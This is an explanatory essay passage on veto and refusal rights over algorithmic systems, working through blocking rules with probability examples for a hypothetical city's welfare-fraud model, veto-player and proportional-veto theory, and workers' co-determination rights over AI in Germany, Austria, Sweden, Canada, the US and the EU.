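The city would then publish the full list of affected groups, with each group's role and the reasons for it, and allow perhaps six weeks for objections. If the housing department wanted to use the fraud scores, housing applicants could point to the published tests and claim seats. The ombudsman, not the city, would rule on the claim. ECNL's *Framework Meaningful Engagement 2.0* (2025), a guide to involving stakeholders, adds a later stage in which the organisation reports what effect people's input had.

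Kim and colleagues also recommend recording who refused to take part or never replied, which few projects do. One of their interviewees thought refusal could reflect mistrust of researchers and their institutions. If the migrants' organisation turns down its seats because it distrusts the welfare department, the city should record that reason and not count the empty seats as consent.

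## Setting the blocking rule and settling disagreement

Absent members help to block a model if the city requires seven of the applicants' council's twelve members to vote for it, but help to approve it if the city requires seven votes against it. In the second case, with four members absent, the objectors need seven of the eight present. The political scientist George Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, describes this effect in the European Parliament, which can propose certain amendments only with a majority of all its members. When a third of them are absent, three quarters of those present must agree.

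The city also has to decide how many objections stop a proposal, and for how long. It has five main options:

- **Any one holder blocks.** A single objection is enough.
- **k of n block.** A set number of holders have to object, such as two out of seven.
- **Only the most exposed group blocks.** Everyone else can comment.
- **A suspensive veto.** An objection forces a delay and a second look, after which officials may go ahead.
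- **A veto with an override.** An objection stops the proposal unless another body sets it aside.

The city can combine a delay or an override with any of the others.

### How many good and bad proposals each rule stops

Suppose all seven of the city's groups, including the finance department and the residents' panel, could hold a veto. Each group independently objects to a good proposal with probability 0.1. A bad proposal harms one group, which objects with probability 0.8, while each of the other six objects with probability 0.1.

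If any one group may block, a proposal survives only when all seven stay silent:

- good proposals stopped = 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%
- bad proposals stopped = 1 − 0.2 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 89%

If two must object, a proposal also survives when exactly one group objects:

- good proposals stopped = 1 − 0.9⁷ − 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 15%
- bad proposals stopped = 1 − 0.2 × 0.9⁶ − (0.8 × 0.9⁶ + 0.2 × 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁵) ≈ 40%

The bracket is the chance that the harmed group objects alone, plus the chance that just one of the other groups does. If only the exposed group may block, the figures are its own probabilities of objecting, 10% and 80%.

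On these assumptions, then, the exposed-group rule beats the two-objection rule on both counts. It stops slightly fewer bad proposals than a veto for everyone, but far fewer good ones. In the earlier example, with eight systems that each do one unit of good and two that each do two units of harm, the net benefit without a veto was 4 units. It rises to 6.4 if only the exposed group may block and to 4.4 if two groups must object, but falls to 3.4 if any group may block. A veto for every group is therefore worse here than no veto, and it would beat the exposed-group rule only if each bad system did more than about 18 units of harm.

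Real groups don't decide independently, because they read the same newspapers and talk to one another. The effect on the results depends on who influences whom. In the first case below, the six unharmed groups share an adviser and always object together or not at all. In the second, they listen to the exposed group, and when it objects, each of them joins with probability 0.5. Each cell gives the shares of good and bad proposals stopped, in that order.

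| Rule | Groups decide separately | The other six act as a bloc | The others often follow the exposed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one group blocks | 52%, 89% | 19%, 82% | 52%, 89% |
| Any two groups block | 15%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 20%, 81% |
| Only the exposed group blocks | 10%, 80% | 10%, 80% | 10%, 80% |

When the other six act as a bloc, the two-objection rule is useless because it stops bad proposals no more often than good ones. When they listen to the exposed group, the rule stops bad proposals about as well as a veto for that group. A rule that requires several objections therefore suits a harmed group with allies, but a small, unpopular group may never find a second objector.

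A different weakness of the exposed-group rule is that the city may name the wrong group. If the city picks the right one with probability *q*, the rule stops a fraction 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) of bad proposals. That is 45% at *q* = 0.5 and 10% if the city always picks wrongly. The rule stops more bad proposals than the two-objection rule only when *q* is above about 43%. For the US hospital algorithm, *q* might have been low because the algorithm's bias was invisible without health records.

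The city could also let any two of the other groups together block a proposal, in case it named the wrong group. That rule stops 82% of bad proposals if the city named the right group and 41% if it didn't, but it also stops 20% of good ones.

Another way to reduce wrongful blocks is to let groups express doubt without blocking. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) studies a vote in which each participant can choose yes, no or veto, and a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. The paper shows that this rule does better than the usual unanimity rules in a broad class of situations. An earlier version of the paper explains that a group that wants to make only changes that hurt nobody must both pool its members' knowledge and protect minorities, and that these two aims are in tension.

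Suppose that four in five mistaken objections in the city are only doubts, which groups would record as a "no" rather than a veto. Each group then wrongly vetoes a good proposal with probability 0.02, and the any-one rule stops 13% of good proposals instead of 52%. If the harmed group still vetoes with probability 0.8, the rule stops 82% of bad proposals. These results depend on groups saving the veto for serious harm.

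### The cost of reaching agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the classic argument about how many people should have to agree. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule by adding up two costs.

External costs are what a person expects to lose through decisions that others make without their consent. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can have their street repaired at the taxpayers' expense, so the town spends far too much on roads. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because anyone can block a decision that would harm them.

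Decision costs are the time and effort spent reaching agreement, plus the value of the agreements that never happen. They rise as more people have to agree, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule requires the consent of *K* out of *N* people, where *K* minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the city's seven groups face external costs of 70 − 10*K* and decision costs of *K*², where *K* is the number of groups that must agree. The total is lowest at *K* = 5, where it is 20 + 25 = 45. Five of the seven groups must then agree, so any three can block. If a proposal could do twice as much damage, external costs would be 140 − 20*K* and the total would be lowest at *K* = 7, so any one group could block.

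Buchanan and Tullock reach the same conclusion in general terms, expecting people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their rights or property and to accept looser rules for most of what governments do. On this view, the city needs a stricter rule for freezing payments than for rewording a letter. Wrongful blocks do harm too because, as they add in another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, failing to act together can leave people with a burden that joint action would have removed.

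The argument works best when people choose a rule without knowing whom later decisions will hurt. In the city, though, everybody knows whom a fraud model will flag. Applicants would choose a strict rule and the finance department a loose one, and no single value of *K* is best for both. The theory accounts for their disagreement but provides no basis for deciding whose interests should count for more.

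In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock point out that people with sharply different interests have the most to fear from one another's decisions, so they want rules close to unanimity, but they also have the most trouble reaching agreement. Buchanan and Tullock therefore advise such communities to decide fewer things together. For the city, that might mean using a model only to sort the post, or not using one at all.

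### How far apart the veto holders are

Counting the people who have to agree can be misleading, because some vetoes add no obstacle. Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The smaller the set of options that every veto player prefers to the status quo, the harder change becomes. He calls this difficulty policy stability. Adding a veto player can shrink the set or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Greater distance between veto players' preferences tends to shrink it.

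Suppose the city now checks 1,200 applications a year. The finance department wants 1,000, caseworkers want 600 and applicants want 500, and each prefers whichever number is closer to its own. Finance would accept anything from 800 to 1,200, while applicants would accept any reduction. If both hold vetoes, the city can move to any number from 800 to 1,200. Giving caseworkers a veto wouldn't change this range, because they too would accept any reduction. Tsebelis would call the caseworkers "absorbed", since their position lies between those of finance and the applicants. But if the city currently checked 800 applications, finance would accept only an increase and applicants only a cut, so their two vetoes would block any change.

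Seven vetoes may therefore not be much more obstructive than two. The extra vetoes matter when a group cares about something the others don't, as the migrants' organisation does about data on languages.

Tsebelis also finds that whoever makes the proposal has an advantage. Starting from 1,200 checks a year, the finance department would propose 1,000, its favourite number, and the applicants would accept because they prefer 1,000 to 1,200. If the applicants made the proposal, they would ask for 800, which finance would just about accept. The vetoes are the same in both cases, but the result differs by 200 checks a year. A group that can only say no has to choose between someone else's preferred option and the status quo, so the city should let veto holders make proposals too, even if it doesn't have to adopt them.

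The European Union's experience suggests how much unanimity can slow lawmaking. From 1987, its governments could pass many laws by a qualified majority (more than half, but less than everyone), where previously each had in practice held a veto. Tsebelis credits this change with hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years. The governments had also agreed that they wanted a single market, so the voting rule probably wasn't the only cause.

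Tsebelis says that whether people like stability depends on whether they like the status quo. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual view in political science that more veto players make a government better at keeping commitments and worse at adapting. With several veto holders, applicants could trust the city's promise that a phone call won't lead to a frozen payment, but they might also wait longer for the city to fix a biased model.

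### The proportional veto

Suppose 60 of 100 people rank three options *a*, *b*, *c* from best to worst, while the other 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. In the city, *a* might be freezing flagged payments immediately, *b* phoning applicants first, and *c* having no model. A majority would choose *a*, which the other 40 people consider the worst option. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) uses this example to introduce a rule that protects the 40 without letting them dictate the result.

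The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the rule in 1981. It lets every group of voters strike out a number of options roughly in proportion to the group's size. With *m* options and *n* voters, a group *T* can strike out

v(*T*) = ⌈*m* × |*T*| / *n*⌉ − 1

options, where |*T*| is the number of people in the group and the brackets mean rounding up. For the 40 people, 3 × 0.4 is 1.2, which rounds up to 2, so they can strike out one option and choose *a*. The 60 can also strike out one, and choose *c*. That leaves *b*, the phone call. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives. For groups that don't overlap, this is easy to see: each can strike out slightly less than its share of the list, so together they can never strike out all of it.

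An ordinary veto leaves things as they are, but under the proportional veto a group can strike out the status quo too. Ianovski and Kondratev describe an older example, a procedure Dennis Mueller published in 1978. Every voter writes a proposal, the status quo is added to the list, and the voters take turns striking out the option they like least. The city's seven groups would start with eight options and end with one, and no group would get its last choice. But the groups would have to choose something, and the result can depend on who goes first.

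The rule also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the list of options. With three options, one group out of seven can't strike out any, because 3/7 rounds up to 1 and the formula then subtracts 1. A long list can be just as unfair. If the finance department lists ten slightly different ways to freeze payments and one way to phone people, a coalition with 30% of the votes can strike out three of the freezes, but seven remain.

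Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, face this problem with AI-written text, where the options are practically endless. They want to improve the Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements a divided group might agree on, but whose voting rule can override a minority to please a slight majority. Under their version of the proportional veto, 30% of participants can block a statement if they all prefer the same 70% or so of the alternatives to it. What counts as 70% depends on how the AI model generates the alternatives, so they say participants must broadly accept that source. The city would likewise need someone neutral to write its options.

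Two other extensions would be useful to the city. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) sets out a general version in which voters can have unequal weights, so the votes of people who face an investigation could count for more than other people's. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the idea to choosing several options at once, as stakeholders do when they pick a set of fairness measures.

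Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) come closest to a real right of refusal in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*. They ask which options a society should consent to, and the answer can be "none". An option can fail because too few people accept it, because it comes at a minority's expense, or because a clearly better one exists. People can help block an option only if they find it unacceptable, and when a minority blocks an option, their rule identifies the coalition responsible.

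One of their rules bases a group's blocking power on its size relative to the number of voters who accept the option. If *s* of *n* voters object and everyone else accepts, the objectors can exclude a share *s*/(*n* − *s*) of the options. For 20 voters out of 100 that share is 25%, for 40 it is 67%, and for 50 it is 100%. A small minority can therefore exclude a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters.

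Dong and colleagues tested several rules on 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, or about one in six, accepting every answer that at least half the people approved let through an answer that a proportional veto would have blocked. In 52 cases, a purely proportional veto let through answers that fewer than half approved. The combined rule avoids both errors by definition, so the more informative result is how often majority approval failed to protect a minority in ordinary data. However, these people were judging a chatbot's answers, not a system that could cut their benefit payments.

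### Settling on a number

Some disagreements are about how much of something to allow. The seven groups want to set a ceiling on the gap in wrongful flags between people with irregular earnings and people with steady wages. A lower ceiling protects irregular earners better but makes the model harder to build. The groups' preferred ceilings are 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 8 and 20 percentage points.

The mean limit is 6, the median is 3, and if any single holder may block, the ceiling is 1. The median and the single-holder veto are both cases of a general rule: when *k* objections are enough to block, the effective ceiling is the *k*th lowest limit. Requiring one objection gives a ceiling of 1, requiring two gives 2, and requiring four out of seven gives the median. For example, a model with a gap of 2.5 points exceeds the limits of two groups, so it fails if two objections block and passes if three are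 needed.

Groups may exaggerate, however, and the rules differ a lot in how they respond.

| Rule | Everyone is honest | The group that wants 20 says 100 | The group that wants 1 says 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 17.4 | 5.9 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Any one holder blocks | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the mean, a group can gain by exaggerating. The group that wants 8 can get exactly 8 by asking for 22. Exaggerating doesn't help with the median, because a group already above the median can't raise it by asking for more. A group can move the median only by crossing to the other side of it, which pushes the result away from what the group wants. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* recommends median-based procedures for setting thresholds because they limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting.

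Under a single-holder veto, a group that wants a ceiling of 1 already gets it and gains nothing by saying 0. But a ceiling of 0 is nearly impossible to meet because chance produces small gaps, so saying 0 is a good way to block the project or to demand something in return for raising the ceiling.

The median also has a serious drawback. If the group that wants 1 consists of the people whom the model wrongly flags, five groups with little at stake can outvote it. Giving that group's number more weight can help. The median falls to 2 if the number counts five times, and if it counts seven times, the median is 1 whatever the other groups choose. The city has to decide how much more the exposed group's view should count, because the calculation doesn't determine the weights.

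### Why combining preferences doesn't replace refusal

A computer could perhaps combine everyone's whole view of how a system should work, much as a median combines seven numbers, and then nobody would need a veto. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. The charity wanted an algorithm to suggest which organisation should get each donation. A fifth of the organisations were receiving 70% of the donations, partly because staff tended to pick recent recipients.

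Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff took part. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, and the researchers trained a model to predict that person's choices. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules. When asked which represented them better, ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rules.

For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. With *m* options, the option in position *k* of a ranking gets *m* − *k* points, and the option with the highest total wins. Participants thought some groups should count for more than others, and on average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A member of staff saw the top twelve options on screen and made the final choice.

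In a simulation on 1,760 past donations, the algorithm spread food much more evenly. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same amount and 100 when one organisation gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These are good results, but the deliveries were simulated, so nobody had to make or accept them.

The people who eat the donated food had no model, so pantry staff spoke for them. The researchers explain that these people knew little about how the charity matched donations, and that the charity didn't have their contact details for privacy reasons.

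Even with everyone included, a combined vote would not give anyone a veto. Suppose the recipient organisations, with 24 votes out of 100, rank plan *x* last of three and plan *y* first, while the other 76 votes rank *x* first and *y* second. Plan *x* wins by 152 points to 124, although the recipients like it least. Participants also could not use their models to vote against having an algorithm, because the models could only rank organisations. One volunteer lost some trust in the charity when she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, her main concerns, but she had no power to block anything over that disagreement.

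More recent methods have the same limit. In *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei estimate how much each stakeholder would value every possible action, then use "compromise functions" to choose one. Refusal is possible only if someone has listed it as an action. The paper also assumes that stakeholders report their preferences honestly and leaves strategic behaviour for later work.

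Combining preferences is a good way to make thousands of small decisions, such as which pantry gets today's bread, because holding a veto vote on each would be impractical. A veto is for the decisions that set up the system, including whether to build it at all. The city could use both, and let groups block a voting scheme whose weights they consider unfair.

### What happens after an objection

An objection should start a procedure with deadlines, or the city may simply wait until the objectors get tired. A reasonable version for the city would have these steps:

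1. **Written reasons.** Within two weeks, the objecting group states what harm it expects, who would suffer it, and what change would remove the objection. If no change would, it says so.
2. **Revision.** The welfare department has 30 days to change the proposal or explain in writing why it won't.
3. **Mediation.** If the group still objects, the two sides have another 30 days with a mediator.
4. **A final decision.** The veto holders vote on the latest version by day 90.

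The two sides can choose the mediator with a small proportional veto. They start with five names and take turns striking one out until each has struck out two. If each side always strikes out its least favourite remaining name, the name left will be among the top three choices of both. Ianovski and Kondratev note that nearly all established rules for choosing arbitrators guarantee a similar result.

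Starting this procedure should be easier than stopping a project permanently. Suppose any of the seven groups can start it, but only the applicants' council can block at the end. On the earlier assumptions, groups would delay 52% of good proposals, and the average delay across all good proposals would be about 47 days, but 89% of bad proposals would get a second look. The delay also gives a group that the city overlooked time to ask the ombudsman to recognise it as the most exposed.

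The same idea works inside the council, where three of the twelve members could start the procedure but a final block would take seven votes. The city should require all seven however many members attend, but let absent members vote by post so that an unavoidable absence doesn't decide the outcome.

A suspensive veto by itself is much weaker, because a department that has already decided can wait out the 90 days. The written answer helps a little, since it gives journalists and councillors something to quote.

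### Holdouts

Suppose the fraud model would save the city $500,000 a year and six of the seven groups have agreed to it. If any one group may block, the seventh can ask for almost anything worth less than $500,000. Buchanan and Tullock describe someone in this position as having "a monopoly of an essential resource (that is, his consent)". Once the groups see this, each has a reason to agree last, and a project that would benefit all of them can fail.

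Requiring more than one objection weakens the monopoly. *The Costs of Decision-Making* gives the example of towns where owners of 20% of the nearby property can block an exception to the zoning rules. An owner who turns down a reasonable offer gets nothing if too few neighbours join the protest. The exposed-group rule instead gives one group the whole monopoly. But if seven of the council's twelve members must object to block a system, at least no individual can sell the council's consent.

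Some trades are fair. If applicants accept more checks in return for phone calls, the trade reduces the harm they objected to. A hardship fund for people whom the model wrongly flags would also be fair. But if the migrants' organisation drops its objection because the city has renewed its grant, the organisation gains while the migrants remain as exposed as before.

The city can make such deals harder by publishing every demand and offer, and by requiring any concession to go to the people at risk, whoever represents them. The ombudsman could also dismiss an objection if the remedy the group asks for has nothing to do with the harm it describes. Some groups will still invent a respectable reason for objecting, and a strict ombudsman may dismiss a few honest but badly worded objections.

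Buchanan and Tullock suggest another remedy, dividing a big decision into small ones. The less a group can gain from each agreement, the less anyone gains by being stubborn. Approving the model for one district for six months gives a holdout much less to bargain with than approving it for the whole city indefinitely.

### Overrides and deadlock

If the applicants' council still says no on day 90, someone has to make the final decision. The veto could stand, or another body could override it, as Congress can override a president's veto in the United States with a two-thirds vote in both houses. In the city, the elected council could override the applicants' veto by a two-thirds vote in public, after answering each of their written reasons. The welfare department should not have this power, because it made the proposal.

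Whether an override helps depends on how well the overriding body can tell good proposals from bad ones. Suppose any one group may block, and the city council overrides 70% of the blocks on good proposals but only 20% of the blocks on bad ones. The share of good proposals stopped falls from 52% to 16%, while the share of bad ones stopped falls only from 89% to 71%. If the council instead overrides half of all blocks without looking closely, both shares fall by half, to 26% of good proposals and 45% of bad ones.

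If the party that runs the welfare department holds 70% of the seats, it can pass a two-thirds override with its own votes, and the applicants' veto does little more than cause a delay. The city could require some of the override votes to come from outside the governing party. It could also rule out overrides when the model has missed a threshold that everyone agreed on before development.

A neutral panel could decide instead, as Germany's conciliation boards do in some disputes between employers and works councils. That would keep the decision away from politicians who want the savings, but the applicants would no longer have a veto if the panel could approve the model over their objections.

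The rules also need a default for when talks fail and nobody has overridden the objection. Whichever side likes the default can wait. The applicants have little reason to compromise if an unapproved model stays off, and the department has none if it goes live on day 91. The city could try a default that neither side likes much, such as a pilot in one district with phone calls only. That would encourage both sides to keep talking, but it would also put into use a model that the people it scores had refused.

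The default should therefore depend on what is at stake. When the dispute is over an update, the city should keep the last approved version unless that version is causing harm. A new model that can freeze payments should stay off by default, because a family that loses its home during a deadlock won't get it back when the talks succeed.

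## Vetoes held by workers

In German workplaces, a disputed system must stay off until the dispute is settled, at least if it could monitor staff. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, a research summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that workers in any German workplace with at least five employees may elect a works council to represent them. The employer needs the council's agreement on certain matters, an arrangement known as co-determination. Courts have spent decades working out how far this right extends, which makes Germany a useful example of how a formal veto over technology works.

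### Software that could monitor staff

Section 87(1) of the Works Constitution Act lists 14 matters that need agreement, including working hours, holiday schedules and bonus rates. The most important for AI is no. 6, which applies when an employer introduces or uses "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees" (English translation hosted by juris).

When applying no. 6, the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, only asks whether a device is suitable for monitoring, according to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*. A literal reading would leave out most AI, since few people design a writing assistant to monitor anyone. But a program that logs who edited a document and when could show how hard somebody works, even if the employer doesn't want to know. Another law firm's guide, CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und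 KI*, concludes that no. 6 usually applies to stand-alone AI systems and to ordinary software with AI components. Its example is Microsoft's Copilot, which writes minutes of meetings and summarises documents.

The court treats no. 6 as a right of defence. If an employer decides to record working time electronically, the council has a say in how, but it can't demand such a system from an employer who doesn't want one.

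Other items on the list can also apply. A model that draws up shift rosters affects working hours, and one that sets bonuses affects pay. A single system may need agreement under several items.

### From an objection to a decision

Suppose a company wants software that scores its call-centre staff on every conversation. Under the Act, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The employer tells the works council about the plan in good time, hands over the documents and discusses the likely effects on staff.
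2. The two sides negotiate a written works agreement. It might allow scores for whole teams but not for individuals.
3. If they can't agree, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board.
4. The board's decision takes the place of an agreement.

Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act* explains that the employer can act only if the council agrees or the board has decided. If the employer switches the software on anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

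A request to prohibit a system must come from the works council responsible for it, however. SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, describes a case in which the works council at one branch of a company asked a court to prohibit a headset system that it considered suitable for monitoring. The Federal Labour Court decided that the system necessarily concerned more than one site, so the local council was not the one responsible.

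Each side appoints the same number of members to the conciliation board, and together they choose an independent chair. If they can't agree on one, the labour court appoints the chair. The chair doesn't take part in the first vote. If that vote is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote. If a board with two members on each side is still split 2–2, the chair's vote makes it 3–2 and in effect decides the matter.

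The board, a neutral panel, can therefore override the council's veto and approve the software. Neither side can stall by boycotting the board, because the members who attend can decide without the others. Either side may appeal to the labour court within two weeks on the ground that the board exceeded its powers.

The employer pays for the board, and the council may not call a strike, so much of the council's bargaining power comes from delay. Suppose the software would save the company €40,000 a month, and the board would take four months and cost €30,000. Even if the employer were certain to win, going to the board would cost it €190,000 in fees and lost savings, so it would do better to accept any restriction that costs less. If the board took only one month, the cost would fall to €70,000, and the council could expect smaller concessions.

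A works agreement binds the employer directly, and employees can waive their rights under it only with the council's consent. Either side can normally end the agreement with three months' notice, but on matters that the board could decide, the old terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them. Giving notice therefore doesn't release an employer from a ban on individual scores, or allow a council that regrets approving the software to have it switched off.

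The Act also contains a small suspensive veto. If most of the elected delegates for young workers and trainees think a works council decision would seriously harm those they represent, they can postpone it for a week. The council can then confirm its decision, and the delegates can't postpone it again.

### Expert help

A German works council can normally call in an outside expert only as far as its duties require. The Act treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the council doesn't have to prove that it needs one. The employer pays for the expert, according to the CHRO Association's toolkit for employers.

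The council still has to agree with the employer on the details, which presumably include who the expert is and what they charge. The two sides can also appoint a permanent expert so they don't have to repeat the discussion for every new tool.

The council can demand any documents it needs for its work, but its members and experts must not disclose trade secrets that the employer has declared confidential. If an expert finds that a scoring model is unreliable, the council can use the finding in negotiations but might not be allowed to give it to a newspaper. This restriction matters because publicity has stopped many systems elsewhere.

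### ChatGPT and the Hamburg court

In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court ruled on whether a works council has a say when employees use ChatGPT. *Germany*, by Schulke and Papke, describes the ruling as the first on that question. A global manufacturer of medical technology had allowed its staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had published guidelines on its intranet. The works council sought a temporary injunction to ban the tools and stop the company from publishing the guidelines (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024).

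The council lost because the court found no right of co-determination under no. 1 (conduct at work), no. 6 (monitoring) or no. 7 (health protection), according to a summary on LexBlog. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the court saw no risk of surveillance because employees used ChatGPT voluntarily and only through a browser. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) stresses that the employer provided no AI infrastructure of its own.

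The Hamburg ruling doesn't establish a general rule that chatbots don't need consent, because it came from a court of first instance deciding an urgent application on unusual facts. If the company had bought accounts for its staff and been able to see their activity, CMS's analysis of no. 6 for Copilot would probably have applied.

Under the ruling, whether using a chatbot requires consent can depend on whose account it is. An employer who wants to avoid negotiating could leave staff to use their own accounts, but would then have much less control over what happens to any confidential data they type in.

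### Decisions outside the council's reach

No. 6 protects workers from monitoring, but gives them no say over what a system does to anyone else. Suppose the invented city is in Germany and hires a private company to investigate benefit fraud. The company's works council could block a dashboard that shows how many flagged files each investigator closes per hour. It couldn't use no. 6 to block the target variable, the data on applicants or the freezing of payments, although these could lead to an applicant losing their home. The council might agree to the dashboard if the company phoned each applicant before freezing their payments, but if the company refused, only the dashboard would go before the conciliation board under no. 6.

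If the city used its own staff, separate laws on staff representation would apply. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb* (Zöllner, 2024) reports that the federal law has no specific rules on AI, which surprised some observers, some of whom want legislators to add them.

No. 6 also doesn't cover the purpose of a product that a company sells to others. Engineers at the firm that built the fraud model could veto a tool that tracks their own work, but not the model. Workers in larger German companies do elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and monitors the executives. They get a third of the seats in firms with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in bigger ones, though shareholders in the bigger firms have a tie-breaking vote. Employees of AI developers who object to their own firm's projects therefore need another source of power.

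The council's rights are also weakest at the start, when it could change the most. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) divides the introduction of algorithmic management (software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work) into goal formation, data production and data usage. No. 6 is most useful in the second and third phases, when a specific device records something about staff. While managers are still choosing goals, the council usually has only the right to information and discussion.

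A works council that can veto a system late in a project can use that power to bargain for earlier influence. At a German telecommunications company, the works council negotiated agreements that require management to consult the council before buying new technology and to set out management's digital plans for the next two years.

### When employers only have to inform or consult

Most rights that workers have over AI are weaker than section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act. According to Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires an employer to inform workers' representatives before it puts a high-risk system into use in the workplace. This duty doesn't require the employer to get their agreement.

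Austria has a stricter rule for monitoring systems that affect human dignity. Eurofound's *Austria* (2023) explains that an employer needs the works council's consent to use such a system, and that using one without a works agreement is illegal. A board cannot give that consent in the council's place.

| Right | What the employer has to do | If workers still object |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, monitoring that affects human dignity | Get the works council's consent | The employer may not use the system |
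| Germany, monitoring (section 87) | Reach agreement with the works council | The system waits for the conciliation board |
| Germany, plans to use AI (section 90) | Inform and consult the works council | The employer decides |
| Sweden, important changes at work | Negotiate with the union | The employer decides |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Inform workers' representatives | The employer decides |

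### Bargaining in Sweden, Ontario and the United States

Swedish employers have to negotiate important changes with the union, but they don't have to reach agreement. In practice, many don't negotiate over AI. Unionen, Sweden's largest union for white-collar workers in private companies, surveyed its local branches, and 83% said their workplace had introduced AI. *AI kommer i små steg* (Feldbaum, 2026) reports that only 16% had discussed or negotiated its introduction or planned to negotiate.

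The second figure is 16 per cent, as the article's text makes clear, although its summary says that "only 16" have negotiated. It includes branches that have merely talked about AI or intend to negotiate, so the share that has actually negotiated must be lower. At most about a fifth of the branches that have seen AI introduced have even discussed it (16 divided by 83). Unionen says that the branches that do negotiate are often large and influential, and are more likely to help evaluate the technology afterwards.

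Unionen's strong local branch at the mining company Boliden negotiated the move to a new personnel system in detail. When the company introduced a system that tracks people's location, the branch negotiated terms to prevent managers from using it to monitor individuals and comment on their toilet breaks. But Andreas Mårtensson, one of the branch's representatives, finds it much harder to know what to do about updates. He asks whether a system is still the one the union negotiated after five years of updates. If Microsoft Teams starts to show where people are, a newly trained representative may not realise there is anything to negotiate.

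In Canada, the Ontario Public Service Employees Union proposed a contract rule requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they expected to use AI. Ontario's hospital workers can't legally strike, so a three-member arbitration board set the terms of the new agreement, which covers 14,000 employees in 65 bargaining units at 57 hospitals. The board rejected the proposal on 17 August 2026 (Canadian HR Reporter, *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table*, 2026).

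The board thought that the contract's existing article on technological change was already broad enough to cover changes related to AI, so the union can presumably rely on that article. But the union didn't get the automatic notice it had asked for, and without notice it may not find out about a system in time to use the article.

Another union, the Canadian Union of Public Employees, wants contracts to ban some uses outright, including facial recognition, emotion recognition and decisions about employees that AI makes alone. Its bargaining guide also recommends keeping AI out of discipline and dismissal. The guide argues that no single clause can protect workers, so locals should review the whole agreement and add protections over several rounds of bargaining. An agreed ban is stronger than a right to object later because the union doesn't have to notice each new system and fight it separately,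 though a list of banned uses can miss new ones.

Unions in the United States have also won protections through bargaining, including limits on surveillance and safeguards against losing jobs to AI, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. For example, the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract barred film and television studios from requiring writers to use AI software. That gave each writer a right to refuse the software, but not a right to stop the studio from using it. The institute wants Congress to strengthen collective bargaining through new laws such as the PRO Act.

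### The EU's planned Quality Jobs Act

European workers already have several individual rights over automated decisions. The EU's data protection law protects people against decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect them. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a decision can still count as automated when a human takes part but has no real influence on it, as OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) explains. Also in 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was merely symbolic.

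People who find work through apps are getting further rights under the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest those decisions. As with other appeals, the system keeps running when workers use these rights.

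*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) points out that the directive covers only platform work, and that the AI Act doesn't cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI. A system can also comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. The paper calls for collective bargaining over how employers design and introduce these systems, and for a rule requiring employers to suspend harmful ones.

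The European Commission hopes to fill some of these gaps with a Quality Jobs Act. It opened a second round of consultation with unions and employers in July 2026. In a statement carried by industriAll Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation replied that the proposals were not ambitious enough and that only binding legislation would be sufficient.

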